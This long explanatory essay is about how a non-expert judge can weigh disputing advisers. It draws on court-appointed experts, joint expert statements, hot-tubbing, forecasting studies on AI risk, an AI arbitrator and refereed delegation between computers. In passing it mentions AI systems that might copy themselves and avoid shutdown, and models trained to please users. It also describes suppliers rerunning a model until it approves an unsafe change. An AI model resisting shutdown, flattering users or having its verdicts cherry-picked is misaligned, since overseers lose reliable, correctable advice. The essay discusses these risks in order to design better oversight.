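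The main limitation for a weak judge is that the questions were mostly about policy and had no correct answer to score the statements against. The Habermas Machine also doesn't check facts, so ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement. Tessler and colleagues repeated the experiment with a representative sample of 200 people in an online citizens' assembly, but the assembly skipped the usual stages of fact-finding and expert testimony. The study therefore shows that a procedure can get people to endorse a common text, but not that the text would help someone else make the right decision.

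### Eight weeks on AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes a smaller study, of two groups whose views were very far apart. For eight weeks in spring 2023, 22 people discussed whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. Eleven were experts who were worried about this. The other eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events. The participants read background material, made forecasts, argued online and on video calls, and looked for cruxes, the questions whose answers would change their minds the most. Those answers were usually due by 2030.

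The two groups hardly converged. The median forecast fell from 25% to 20% among the worried experts and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics. Even this small change had other causes, as three of the six worried experts who lowered their forecasts attributed it to the attention AI risk had attracted since the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding or lack of effort can't easily explain the gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well, and the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried expert 31.

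One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could do things such as copy itself and avoid shutdown. Theoretical arguments had not moved the sceptics, but they would take such a finding seriously, and the worried experts would relax somewhat if years of progress passed without one. Yet the Forecasting Research Institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

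A single answer could still matter a lot to one person. The Institute gives the example of someone whose forecast is 25% and who thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening. Their forecast would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. But the questions that mattered most often differed between the two groups. The worried experts wanted to know about progress in making AI safe, while the sceptics wanted to know about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power.

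The participants did learn where they disagreed. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 (90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried experts). They differed on how soon AI would go far beyond human abilities, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median worried expert expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Their forecasts for a wider range of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years were closer, at 40% and 30%. A policymaker could learn much more from these findings than from the two original forecasts. For example, near-term economic growth from AI turned out to be a poor crux, although people often argue about it.

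The study had only 22 participants, many of them recruited through its funder and the funder's wider community, so the exact figures don't mean much. Its topic was also among the hardest to settle. By contrast, two reviewers who disagree about a dosing program can quickly run it again, so finding the crux of their disagreement should bring them much closer to an answer.

It may also be possible to map a disagreement without the two sides' cooperation. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analysed what leading optimists and pessimists about AI said on a popular podcast, and likewise traced their disagreement over its risks mainly to different forecasts and ideas of cause and effect, not to different morals. This needed no extra time from the speakers, but an observer can only work from the reasons people give in public, which may not be the reasons that persuaded them.

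### Agreeing to something vague

People may endorse a statement because each can read it differently. Sabien retells a story about Sherman Kent, a CIA official in the 1950s, whose analysts had all agreed to describe something in a report as a "serious possibility". When Kent asked what they meant, their answers ranged from a 20% to an 80% chance.

Tessler and colleagues found that 155 outsiders rated the Habermas Machine's statements as clearer and more informative than the human mediators' statements, which is some evidence that they were not just vague. But a follow-up essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, warns that optimising for endorsement in much larger groups might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that the original results can't distinguish people who reasoned their way to common ground from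 people who were given a framing everyone could accept. The rise in group agreement suggests that more than the wording changed, but people can also converge without good reasons.

Tessler and colleagues point out that members may endorse a statement as a fair record of their disagreement without sharing all the views in it. That is reasonable in politics, but it is a problem for a manager who takes two signatures to mean that both reviewers believe what they signed.

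Both reviewers could sign the sentence "the new version handles missing kidney tests safely in nearly all cases" while A means 99.99% of cases and B means 95%. They would then agree only on the wording. If they instead write that 40 of the hospital's last 5,000 patients had no kidney test from the past six months, they agree on a fact that the manager can check. They may still disagree about what it implies, because A expects doctors to catch a wrong dose and B doesn't. Hertwig and Kahneman likewise ended up with the same data and different explanations.

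A manager can test for vagueness by asking each reviewer to put a number on every important phrase before they compare answers. CFAR makes clarifying terms the first step in double crux, and notes that a disagreement often disappears once the ambiguity is gone. Clarifying terms can also reveal a disagreement that the wording had hidden, as it did with Kent's analysts, and the manager needs to know about that.

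Precise sentences are harder to agree on, so advisers who must write a shared text have an incentive to keep it vague. Mellers and colleagues reduce this incentive by letting each rival write a separate discussion of whatever remains in dispute. Joint statements by expert witnesses can reduce it in much the same way.

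## The case for a neutral expert chosen by the judge

Advisers who must agree on a briefing can weaken its claims, and those who argue opposing sides can slant the evidence. A judge can avoid both problems by appointing a neutral expert, who doesn't need either side's approval and has no side to defend. But the judge has to choose that expert well in a field the judge doesn't understand.

### How courts appoint an expert

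US federal judges can appoint experts under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, with or without a request from a party (Gross 1991, *Expert Evidence*). The judge can ask both sides for names and encourage them to agree on one, but makes the final choice. The expert receives instructions in writing or at a conference with the parties, and must report the findings to both sides. Either side can question the expert under oath before trial (a deposition), call the expert as a witness and cross-examine. Both sides can still bring their own experts. In most civil cases the judge divides the expert's fee between the parties, though the loser usually ends up paying it. The judge also decides whether to tell the jury that the court appointed the expert.

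Rule 706 therefore keeps most of the adversarial checks, but a judge can avoid many of them by appointing a technical adviser instead. *Court-Appointed Experts*, a chapter by Cecil and Willging in a manual for judges, describes an adviser who confers with the judge in private, gives no evidence and normally faces no cross-examination. Such appointments are meant for unusually difficult cases.

England and Wales took a different approach in 1999, when new civil procedure rules let a court limit the evidence on an issue to one expert for both sides. The parties normally choose this single joint expert together. If they can't agree, the court can choose from a list they supply or in some other way. Each party can send the expert instructions, with a copy to the other side, and both are liable for the fee. Unlike a Rule 706 expert, who is added to the parties' own experts, a single joint expert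 usually replaces them. This saves money but removes the people most likely to notice a mistake in the report. A party with good reason to be dissatisfied can ask the court for permission to use another expert.

### The trouble with hired experts

Both sides in a car crash case have to rely on the few people who saw it, but thousands of doctors could testify about the injuries. Gross points out that a lawyer can search among them in secret, choose one whose opinion and manner suit the client, pay for the testimony and help prepare it. Suppose 95 of 100 specialists think a drug is harmless and five think it dangerous. A judge who hears one expert from each side sees an even split, while a specialist picked at random would report the majority view 95% of the time.

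John Henry Wigmore, who wrote a leading American treatise on evidence, gradually came to favor neutral experts. Gross traces the change through the treatise's editions. In the first, at the start of the twentieth century, Wigmore was unsure whether reform was worthwhile. By the second, in 1923, he thought the existing method had plainly failed. He wanted the state to pay experts and the court to summon them, and called this "inevitably the way of the future".

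Gross's main example of the problem is *Wells v. Ortho Pharmaceutical*, a 1980s case about whether a spermicide had caused a child's birth defects. The judge sat without a jury, heard two weeks of evidence and explained carefully whom he believed. He trusted the plaintiffs' main expert partly because the expert answered questions fairly and openly. None of the experts who persuaded him was an epidemiologist, and he gave little weight to a distinguished epidemiologist on the other side, who had sounded less certain under cross-examination. He awarded $5.1 million, although according to Gross no credible scientific evidence showed that the product ever causes birth defects.

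Gross considers the judge honest and thorough, which makes the case more worrying. A judge who can't assess an argument may rely on the speaker's manner instead, and a party can choose an expert whose manner is persuasive. An advisory panel of the US Food and Drug Administration had found no need for a warning on spermicides, but the judge in *Wells* discounted its finding, partly because one of the defence experts had been a consultant to the panel. He might have found it harder to dismiss an epidemiologist he had chosen himself.

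### Why judges rarely use the power

Over thirty US states and territories had adopted provisions for court-appointed experts by 1991, but courts seldom used them. Gross found 1,748 appearances by the parties' experts in reports of 529 civil jury trials in California in 1985 and 1986, but no mention of a court-appointed expert.

In *Court-Appointed Experts*, Cecil and Willging (1993) asked federal trial judges why they rarely appointed experts. They sent a questionnaire to all 537 active district judges, received 431 replies, and interviewed most of those who had made an appointment. Only 86 judges, or 20%, had ever appointed an expert under Rule 706, and just over half of those had done so once. Yet 87% of the judges who answered the question thought such experts would be helpful in at least some cases.

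Cecil and Willging also asked 81 judges why appointments were so rare. Judges could give more than one reason.

| Reason | Judges who gave it |
|---|---|
| Few cases need such unusual help | 50 |
| Respect for the adversarial system | 39 |
| Difficulty finding a suitable neutral expert | 14 |
| Difficulty arranging payment | 14 |
| Judges notice the need too late | 13 |
| Judges don't know the procedure | 11 |

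Some of these obstacles reinforce each other. The parties rarely suggest an appointment, so the judge has to notice the need, often just before trial, when there may be no time to find anyone. If an expert is appointed, a party may have to help pay for testimony that damages its case. If one party is too poor to pay, the judge must either ask the other to cover the whole cost or give up on appointing an expert.

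Keeping a list of available experts solves only part of the problem. Gross describes a New York scheme that recruited a panel of doctors for personal injury cases. Even in its first two years, courts used the panel in only 3% to 6% of such trials in the counties it covered, and by 1976 they had mostly stopped using it. A similar panel in Los Angeles went 22 months without an appointment. Gross concluded that the use of neutral experts should be compulsory in some cases, because leaving it to judges and lawyers had repeatedly failed.

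Judges who appointed an expert often chose informally. In 41 of 66 appointments the parties made no suggestions, and in 29 of those 41 the judge relied on personal or professional contacts. Some appointed friends or former law clerks, and one took advice from his wife, who worked in the relevant field. Cecil and Willging found no sign that this had caused harm, but they warned that a judge's acquaintances might hold a narrow range of views. Only six judges reported difficulty finding someone neutral. That figure is probably too low, because judges who gave up the search made no appointment and were mostly left out of this part of the study.

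When an appointment works, the expert can help the judge get new evidence as well as choose between the parties' accounts. One judge had to decide whether a school for children with disabilities could be built on a site said to lie on an earthquake fault. Excellent experts on both sides contradicted each other, and the defendants had denied access for testing that might have settled the matter. After the trial, the judge reopened the case and appointed an expert, who recommended specific tests. The judge ordered them, they ruled out the danger, and construction went ahead. If the judge had only weighed the existing arguments, the judge could have ruled against the plaintiffs for lack of proof, but would not have known whether the site was safe.

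Even the possibility that a judge will appoint a neutral expert can improve adversarial argument. About a third of the judges who had appointed one expert said they had also threatened to appoint one to encourage a settlement. One judge, who had never appointed anyone, found that raising the subject led lawyers either to settle or to moderate their expert's position. An extreme claim is riskier if a neutral specialist may soon comment on it. The hospital manager could use the same threat with reviewers A and B, if they believe the manager would carry it out.

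### The breast implant panels

The best-known use of neutral experts in US courts came in the 1990s, after many thousands of women sued the makers of silicone breast implants, claiming that silicone had caused diseases of the immune system and connective tissue. In 1996 Robert Jones, a federal judge in Oregon, brought in four technical advisers, who helped him question both sides' experts at a hearing. He then excluded the plaintiffs' expert testimony that implants caused these diseases.

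The same year, Sam Pointer, the judge in Alabama who was coordinating the federal cases, appointed a national panel under Rule 706. Its four members came from immunology, epidemiology, toxicology and rheumatology. He asked them what existing research showed about a link between implants and disease, and left questions about individual women to their own trials. The panel reported about two years later, at the end of 1998, and found no reliable evidence that the implants caused these diseases. Lawyers for both sides questioned the panel members, and the court recorded the testimony for use in other trials.

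This question suited a panel because one general answer could serve thousands of cases. But the answer came too late to affect much of the compensation. Dow Corning, the largest manufacturer, had filed for bankruptcy in 1995 and agreed to a $3.2 billion settlement months before the panel reported. The manager of a single hospital could hardly justify two years of work by four scientists, but a regulator might if hundreds of hospitals used programs that handled missing kidney tests the same way.

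A court can also give an expert a much narrower question. In their manual chapter, Cecil and Willging describe a case in which residents blamed a nearby factory for contaminating their drinking water. The residents' experts had estimated eleven years of exposure from a single measurement taken two years after the last alleged exposure. The court asked a specialist only whether this was acceptable scientific practice, not whether the factory had made anyone ill. She said it wasn't, the court excluded the estimate, and the residents lost because they had no other evidence of exposure.

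### Do people defer to a neutral expert?

Critics fear that the expert will decide the case instead of the judge or jury. Cecil and Willging asked judges in interviews whether the disputed issue had turned out as the expert advised. Of the 58 who answered, 51 said yes and two said no. The expert's testimony also seemed to dominate most of the dozen jury trials the judges described. In one group of cases, a court-appointed doctor examined many workers who claimed their working conditions had harmed them, and the jury followed the doctor's finding on every worker, whichever side it favoured.

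A judge's agreement with an expert doesn't prove that the expert influenced the judge. If an expert is right 90% of the time and a judge working independently is right 80% of the time, they will agree on 74% of yes-or-no questions even if the judge never reads the expert's report. But these judges mostly appointed experts because they couldn't decide, so influence seems likely. Cecil and Willging add that such influence is natural when the other evidence is missing or evenly balanced. Still, 21 of the 51 judges volunteered that the expert's opinion was not the only factor, or not the most important one.

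Older figures from actual juries suggest less deference. Gross cites 24 verdicts in a federal court in Pennsylvania between 1958 and 1964, in trials where a doctor from a neutral panel testified. Fifteen matched the doctor's report, compared with about twelve expected from coin tosses, so these jurors did not treat the doctors as infallible.

In *Of Juries and Court-Appointed Experts*, Brekke, Enko and colleagues (1991) showed 686 registered voters a video of a re-enacted rape trial, and 540 of them then deliberated as jurors. The expert testified about either rape trauma syndrome or a polygraph (lie detector) test. The expert was either adversarial or neutral, and the testimony was either one-sided or balanced. A control group heard no expert. Jurors gave the neutral expert's testimony no more weight than the adversarial expert's, and those who deliberated responded less to the content of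 the neutral expert's testimony than to that of the adversarial expert's.

The last result points to a problem that critics of neutral experts seldom discuss. A jury that responds little to the content of a neutral report may miss the one sentence that matters, even if it doesn't object to the expert. It isn't clear why this happened, or whether it would happen with a judge who had asked for the report. However, in a 2020 Canadian experiment, students acting as jurors understood scientific evidence somewhat better when a court-appointed expert presented it, although they still paid a lot of attention to the expert's manner.

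Another way to reduce partisanship is to hide the client from the expert. Robertson and Yokum (2012), in *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts*, studied a scheme in which one side asks an intermediary to choose and pay a specialist, who reviews the case without knowing which side asked. The bias this addresses may be very large. They cite a study of chest X-rays in asbestos cases in which radiologists hired by the plaintiffs' lawyers found abnormalities 95.9% of the time, while a supposedly independent panel found them 4.5% of the time. But defence lawyers had arranged for that panel, so its neutrality was also questionable.

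Robertson and Yokum showed 275 mock jurors a staged medical malpractice trial with an expert on each side. When neither expert was blinded, 46% of jurors found the doctor negligent. A blinded expert roughly doubled or halved the odds of that finding, depending on which side the expert testified for. From 46%, that would be a change to about 63% or 30%. Damages also rose or fell by over $100,000.

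The jurors' trust was not always helpful, however. Robertson and Yokum had written the case so that the doctor's care was negligent, and the blinded expert was more persuasive even when defending that care. Blinding gives a judge a reason to think the expert is sincere, but a sincere expert can still be wrong. It is also unclear why these jurors responded to neutrality when those in the earlier experiment didn't. Perhaps it was because they could compare the blinded expert with an ordinary hired one in the same trial.

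### Who decides what is neutral?

Gross is unpersuaded by opponents of court-appointed experts, who argue that no expert is truly impartial and that appointment by the court makes a fallible expert look infallible. People rely on their own doctors and builders without thinking them infallible, and he sees no reason why they should lose that scepticism in court. Some judges in the 1993 study were more pessimistic. One said that most fields have no neutral position, and that choosing the expert amounts to deciding the case.

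A recent dispute over the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* shows how hard it can be to keep a neutral source that one side rejects. The manual briefs judges on science in general, not for a particular case. It is produced by the Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the US federal courts, and the National Academies, which advise the country on science. The fourth edition appeared in December 2025 with a new chapter on climate science. Nearly two dozen lawsuits were seeking to make fossil fuel companies pay for the effects of climate change, so a great deal of money could depend on how judges viewed the science.

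On 29 January 2026, McCuskey (2026), West Virginia's attorney general, wrote to the Center on behalf of a group of Republican state attorneys general. Columbia Law School's *Defending the Climate Science Reference Guide* (2026) reports that 27 of them demanded that the Center withdraw the chapter immediately, and that 22 also urged Congress to investigate the Center and perhaps end its funding. On 6 February, Rosenberg (2026), the judge who directs the Center, replied in one sentence that it had omitted the chapter, without giving a reason. *Democratic AGs urge revival of judicial manual's climate chapter* (Clark, 2026) reports that the Center later said it had acted because of Republican threats to its funding.

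The National Academies kept the chapter online at first. In July President Trump told officials to examine the Academies' funding (Clark, 2026, *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process*). On 7 August the National Academy of Sciences announced that the chapter would stay off its website during an independent review of the process that had produced it, not of the validity of climate science (*NAS to Conduct Process Review of Chapter in Reference Manual*, 2026).

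The two sides had different ideas of neutrality. ProPublica (2026) quotes West Virginia's solicitor general, who objected that the chapter treated some questions as resolved while courts were still hearing arguments about them. The chapter's writers replied, through the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law (2026), that the disputed statements came directly from findings of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research, including the finding that human influence drives ocean warming. The writers have the better argument on this point, because if a lawsuit were enough to make a scientific finding contested, any party could remove an inconvenient fact from a neutral briefing by disputing it in court.

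The objections to the authors' independence are more serious. Cecil and Willging define a neutral expert as someone whose answers are consistent with generally accepted knowledge and who has no significant ideological, financial or professional interest in related questions. One of the two authors is a fellow of the Sabin Center at Columbia University. Pielke (2026), a critic of the chapter, alleges in *“Behind the Scenes” at the National Academies* that its sections on linking extreme weather to climate change took more than 40% of their text from a 2020 article. That article's lead author directs the Sabin Center and works with the law firm that represents most of the cities and counties suing the companies. A judge would want to know about the overlap, especially in a section that could help decide who pays, even though it would not make the science wrong.

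*Top U.S. science advisory body removes climate chapter from judge's manual* (Mogensen, 2026) reports that the chapter's authors answered that scientists and judges had reviewed it to the same standard as the rest of the manual. House Republicans wanted reviewers with differing views on climate science. Such a review might have exposed weak passages, but it could also have given reviewers with fringe views an effective veto.

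The removal left judges with no briefing on the subject, even on basics such as how the greenhouse effect works. It also showed that an expert's independence depends partly on the independence of whoever appoints them. The Center could have faced a threat to its budget even if it had chosen authors with no ties to either side.

### Appointing a neutral AI model

The hospital manager could appoint an AI model to examine the new dosing program, but would first need to know who developed the model. A model from the company that sells the program has a conflict of interest, and one from the same family as the coding agent may make the same mistakes. A model from another supplier could still be biased toward the manager's preference if the manager had revealed one and the developer had trained the model to please users.

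Blinding is easier with a model than with a doctor. The manager can remove the supplier's name from the files, conceal which reviewer made which argument, and start a new session with nothing from earlier ones. Removing the name won't help if the model can recognise the supplier's code from its style. The manager should also keep a record of the exact instructions, since asking "Is there any reason to delay this change?" can produce a different answer from asking "Is this change safe?"

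The manager would also need to know how many times anyone had asked the model. Suppose a model wrongly approves an unsafe change in one run out of ten, and the runs are independent. A supplier who can run it ten times and submit the most favourable answer has a 65% chance of getting at least one approval. Using a blinded human expert has the same weakness if the client can discard unwelcome opinions and ask someone else, but the client pays a fee for each attempt. The manager can prevent this by running the model directly, fixing the number of runs beforehand and keeping every result.

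A model's general reputation is weak evidence of whether it can do this particular job. A better test would use old changes to similar programs, some of which later turned out to be faulty. It should also include sound changes, because a model that rejects everything will catch every fault. The cases should be ones the model is unlikely to have seen in training, since otherwise the model may remember the answers.

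Finally, the model needs access to more than the reviewers' reports. If it can run the program on patients with no recent kidney test, it can provide evidence that neither reviewer produced, as the expert did in the school case. The manager could then borrow a practice from three of the judges Cecil and Willging interviewed, who asked their expert for a preliminary report and let the expert revise it only after reading what the parties' experts had written. If the model drops a warning as soon as reviewer A objects, without new evidence, the manager has reason to distrust the revised report.

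## Agreeing what can be agreed and contesting the rest

A manager who already has two reviewers can combine an agreed briefing with opposing arguments. English civil courts routinely ask opposing experts to agree on what they can and argue only about the rest. Computer scientists have a version of this procedure in which the judge reaches the right answer as long as one adviser is honest.

### The joint statement

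In England and Wales, each side's expert normally writes a separate report, and the two sides exchange them. Under rule 35.12 of the Ministry of Justice's *Part 35*, the court can then order the experts to meet and write a joint statement, including a summary of their reasons for any disagreement. David Grant, a judge who worked on the Civil Justice Council's *Concurrent Expert Evidence and ‘Hot-Tubbing’ in English Litigation Since the ‘Jackson Reforms’* (2016), called the joint statement "often one of the most valuable documents in the case".

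The experts' job is to narrow the dispute. *The planning preparation and pitfalls of the experts meeting*, a guide by the law firm Stewarts, quotes the official direction that they are not there to settle the case. Two surgeons can agree that an earlier operation would have saved a patient's leg, but the parties decide whether to offer or accept money. Deka Chambers' *Practice points on expert discussions and joint reports* (2018) adds that the experts' joint statement should record any further action they recommend. These recommendations could be the most useful part of the statement for a weak judge. Reviewers who disagree about the dosing program may still agree on which trial run would resolve their disagreement.

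Lawyers help the experts draw up an agenda, but under the court's practice direction they may not attend the meeting unless the court orders otherwise or the parties and experts all agree. St John's Chambers' *Part 35 and the Experts’ Joint Statement* (2019) mentions a suggestion that patients who sue doctors should be able to attend or send someone, so that they don't suspect a "stitch up" by the profession. Even then, the patient or their representative should not join in the discussion. It is reasonable to fear that a lawyer in the room might stop an expert from conceding a point, and also that two doctors left alone might protect a third.

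An expert whose opinion changes significantly after the discussion must explain why in the statement. If reviewer B first called the new dosing program unsafe and then signed a statement that it was acceptable, the manager could read why B's opinion had changed.

Nobody may refer to the experts' discussion at trial unless the parties agree, which lets the experts speak freely. But the parties can't keep the resulting joint statement from the judge. isurv's *Robin Ellis Ltd v Malwright Ltd* summarises a 1999 construction case in which the court held that neither side can claim the statement is confidential, because it exists to assist the court. The experts' agreement doesn't bind the parties unless they expressly accept it. A joint statement is therefore weaker than a stipulation, although a party that rejects a point in it may have to argue against its own expert.

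### Questioning the experts together

In concurrent evidence, or hot-tubbing, the experts answer questions together instead of one after the other. England borrowed the practice from Australia, tried it in Manchester from 2010 and added it to the court rules in 2013. The experts take the oath together, and the judge works through an agenda of the disagreements in their joint statement. The judge asks each expert for a view and may invite the other to comment or ask questions. The lawyers can then ask questions to fill gaps, but they don't usually cross-examine in full.

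In 2016 the Civil Justice Council surveyed 14 judges, 33 lawyers and 51 expert witnesses on whether concurrent evidence had achieved its main aims.

| Aim | Judges who said yes | Lawyers who said yes | Experts who said yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving time at the hearing | 6 of 6 | 56% | 73% |
| Saving the parties money | 2 of 6 | 28% | 45% |
| Improving the quality of the evidence | 5 of 6 | 84% | 60% |
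| Helping the court decide disputed issues | 6 of 6 | 94% | 71% |

These are favourable results from a small and probably sympathetic group. Only seven of the judges had ordered the procedure, and six of them answered these questions. Most of the lawyers knew it from arbitration, and only four had seen it in an English or Welsh court. The experts were almost evenly split on whether the procedure made them more neutral, with 44% saying yes and 42% saying no.

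Nearly 40% of the experts said the judge had not asked them the same questions as their opponent, and one said the discussion was almost a case of "who dominates wins". Another pointed out that a judge who doesn't yet understand the field may not ask the questions that would clarify it. This is a serious weakness if the judge is a hospital manager who has never heard of the missing kidney tests. It would be safer for the two reviewers to draft the agenda and question each other.

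The Civil Justice Council also warned that experts may appear to agree in a joint report, or in the session, when they don't. Cross-examination might reveal the disagreement, so the Council suggested that judges consider letting the lawyers ask questions after each topic. It advised against using concurrent evidence on an expert's competence, independence or credibility if one side seriously challenges them. That exception could cover many disputes between AI reviewers, because the judge often has reason to doubt their independence.

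### Experiments with experts and jurors

Supporters hope that experts who have to work together will become less partisan. Perillo, Perillo and colleagues (2021) tested this with clinicians and advanced doctoral students in clinical psychology, who judged whether a defendant was criminally responsible. The researchers identified whether each participant tended to favour the prosecution or the defence, then randomly assigned them to adversarial, concurrent or court-appointed testimony. Before testifying, the concurrent experts wrote a joint report on what they agreed and disagreed about.

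The joint report made almost no difference. Across the types of testimony, prosecution experts rated the defendant 1.87 standard deviations more responsible than defence experts did, which is a very large gap. The ratings of concurrent and adversarial experts differed by only 0.04. The bias did not fade as the case went on, though the number of participants fell from 93 at the first stage to 48 at the last. Because the experts already leaned one way, the experiment can't separate the effect of working for a side from the effect of prior opinions. But lawyers in real cases can choose experts who already lean their way, so the combination is realistic.

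This was one of three studies in a project for the US National Science Foundation. According to the project report on Grantome, a database of research grants, the prior leanings of court-appointed experts did not affect their ratings. In another study, members of the public watched a one-hour robbery trial in which the defendant pleaded insanity. When the experts testified adversarially, the jurors sided with the expert who had better credentials, regardless of the strength of the evidence, but credentials had no effect when the experts testified concurrently. In the third study, lawyers rated highly biased experts as the most desirable under either procedure, although 56% said they would hire a well-qualified expert with little bias.

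Krauss, Gongola and colleagues (2018), in *Mental state at time of offense in the hot tub*, found less benefit for jurors. They tested 150 people from a jury pool, also with an insanity case. Neither concurrent testimony nor court appointment changed the verdicts, and concurrent testimony didn't improve comprehension. The jurors' existing views of the insanity defence mattered more. The two results may be compatible, because a procedure can stop jurors from following the expert with the better credentials without changing the average verdict.

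So the mixed procedure may help the person judging, but there is little sign that it makes the advisers fairer. A manager who uses it should expect reviewer A to still favour acceptance after signing a joint statement with B.

### When the statement isn't joint

Experts can comply with an order to write a joint statement without really discussing anything. In *When the joint statement is no more than really two statements* (Rix, 2024), an expert witness recalls drafting statements before several meetings, only for the other side's experts to say they would send text to insert. Rix also objects to experts who wait until they are in the witness box to concede a point they could have conceded in the meeting.

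The Expert Witness Institute's *When the joint statement is no more than really two statements* identifies a cryptocurrency case, the High Court's *D'Aloia v Persons Unknown* (2024), in which two blockchain experts did much the same. The claimant said that fraudsters had taken about £2.5 million from him. He tried to show through expert tracing that some of it had reached an account at the exchange Bitkub, but he lost on that point. An agreed list of transfers, with the first disputed one marked, would have been much easier for a judge to use than two separate statements.

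A statement can also become a running argument, in which one expert writes a paragraph of reasons, the other adds a rebuttal, and the first answers it. The judge then has a longer version of the reports that the statement was meant to simplify. Loaded or overlapping questions on the agenda make this worse, because each expert has to explain why the question is unfair before answering it. A strict word limit would help, but it wouldn't help the judge see which disagreements matter.

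### One model with switches

*A new model for joint expert statements* (Glowka, Giles and Resch, 2022) proposes that experts who disagree about damages build a single valuation model together. The judge would decide each disputed assumption and immediately see the effect on the total. The Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Arbitration Tech Toolbox* describes how to do this in a spreadsheet, with one page where the tribunal can switch between scenarios or change a single figure.

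The dosing reviewers could use the same method. Suppose they agree that 800 of every 100,000 patients have no recent kidney test, but disagree about how often an old result would lead to an overdose and how often doctors would fail to catch the wrong dose. Given estimates of those two rates, the model gives the expected number of overdoses per 100,000 patients.

| | Doctors miss 10% of wrong doses (A's estimate) | Doctors miss 20% of wrong doses (B's estimate) |
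|---|---|---|
| 2% of old results lead to a wrong dose (A's estimate) | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 10% of old results lead to a wrong dose (B's estimate) | 8 | 16 |

The manager can see that the reliability of old results matters more than the vigilance of doctors. If the reviewers have also agreed that the hospital should refuse the change unless it would harm fewer than one patient in 100,000, the manager doesn't need to settle either dispute, because even A's figures lead to refusal. Two separate reports could easily have left this out, since A would have had no reason to do the calculation.

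One arbitration shows how useful such a model can be, and how a judge can still go wrong with it. In the dispute behind *Doglemor Trade Ltd & Ors v Caledor Consulting Ltd & Anor*, a 2020 High Court case, a businessman had an option to buy 30% of a Russian haulage group for $60 million. The other side admitted breaking the agreement, so the arbitrators only had to value the shares. The two experts used essentially the same method, but one valued the shares at $174 million and the other at nothing. The arbitrators told the parties to produce an agreed model into which the arbitrators could enter their own findings, and later called it "an indispensable tool".

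They valued the business at $305 million before debts. They should have subtracted $90 million for past taxes and $3 million for other items, leaving $212 million. Thirty per cent of that is about $64 million, or $4 million more than the option price. Instead they added the $90 million, although the model included an instruction to enter it as a negative number. This raised their valuation of the group to $392 million and the damages to $58 million.

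The losing side asked for a correction two days after the date of the 275-page award. The arbitrators apologised but refused, saying they had never applied the model mechanically and would have reconsidered other figures if they had seen such a low total. The High Court held that the mistake was a serious irregularity causing substantial injustice, and it would not let the arbitrators reopen the whole valuation.

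The agreed model made the error easy to find and its effect easy to calculate. But it also restricted the arbitrators, who noted that they could not enter a profit margin of their own, only one built up from the items the parties had listed. Advisers who agree on a model also decide which questions the judge can answer with it. In the dosing case, there should at least be a blank row for a risk that neither reviewer has included.

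### An AI arbitrator with a confirmed summary

The American Arbitration Association, which administers private arbitrations, has built an agreement step into an AI system. The system became available in November 2025 for construction disputes with two parties and no live witnesses, according to the association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). Both parties have to opt in.

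The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* explains the procedure. The parties submit their claims and evidence, the AI summarises them, and each party checks the summary for accuracy. Once both have done so, the AI analyses the evidence and drafts a decision with citations to the record. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it where necessary and issues the final decision. The law firm Dechert also describes a case summary that both parties review, and says the association plans to extend the system to other kinds of dispute in 2026.

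The parties confirm that the AI has understood their claims, without agreeing that the claims are true. This is closer to agreeing what a witness would say than to agreeing a fact. It should still prevent the summary from omitting a party's best argument, since a builder whose best argument was missing would have a strong reason to object.

But the parties don't see the draft decision, so the human arbitrator has to find any mistakes in the AI's reasoning or arithmetic alone. In the haulage case, three leading arbitrators missed a wrong sign that the losing party spotted almost at once. Showing both parties the draft calculation and giving them a short time to point out errors might be an easy improvement, although some would use it to argue the case again.

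### The science court

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz similarly wanted to separate agreed from disputed facts in public policy. In 1967 he proposed an institution for judging scientific questions, which became known as the science court, and a US government task force developed the idea in the 1970s. Each side would list its factual claims, and the other would accept or challenge them. Claims that both accepted would become agreed statements. A mediator would try to reword the challenged claims until both sides could accept them. Only claims still in dispute would go to cross-examination, before a panel of scientists from neighbouring fields with no stake in the result. The panel would report on the facts and leave the policy to elected officials.

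The US government never set up a permanent science court. In the 1970s the governor of Minnesota suggested a science court for a dispute over a high-voltage power line, but the sides couldn't agree on terms. A farmer who objects to a power line may care more about who decides than about its electric field. An agreed list of facts won't settle such a dispute, and a side that expects to lose on the facts has little reason to help write the list.

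### Finding the step where two computers disagree

The mixed procedure works best when the judge can narrow any dispute until it is small enough to check. In 2011 the computer scientists Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum presented a practical system for this, called refereed delegation. A judge with a weak computer asks two stronger computers, called provers, to run the same program. If their answers match, the judge accepts them. If not, the judge finds out which prover is wrong without repeating the whole computation.

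Suppose reviewers A and B both run the new dosing program, which takes a million steps, on the same patient's record. A reports a dose of 400 milligrams and B reports 480. The manager's laptop requests a fingerprint from each of the computer's entire memory after step 500,000. (A fingerprint is a short code, and it is practically impossible to find two different memories with the same one.) If the fingerprints match, the laptop searches the second half of the run next, and if they differ, it searches the first half. Each round halves the range, so after about 20 rounds only one step is left. A and B agree on the memory before that step but disagree on the memory after it.

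The laptop then carries out that step. If it multiplies 80 by 5 and B's result is 480, B loses. The laptop doesn't need a copy of the whole memory, because a prover can use the fingerprint to prove what the few relevant entries contained.

This method needs at least one honest prover that has run the program correctly. An honest prover never accepts a false fingerprint, so whenever the two provers agree on the memory at some point, they are both right. If both give the same wrong answer, there is no dispute, and the judge accepts it without checking anything. One honest prover is still enough when more than two take part, because it will win its dispute with any of the others.

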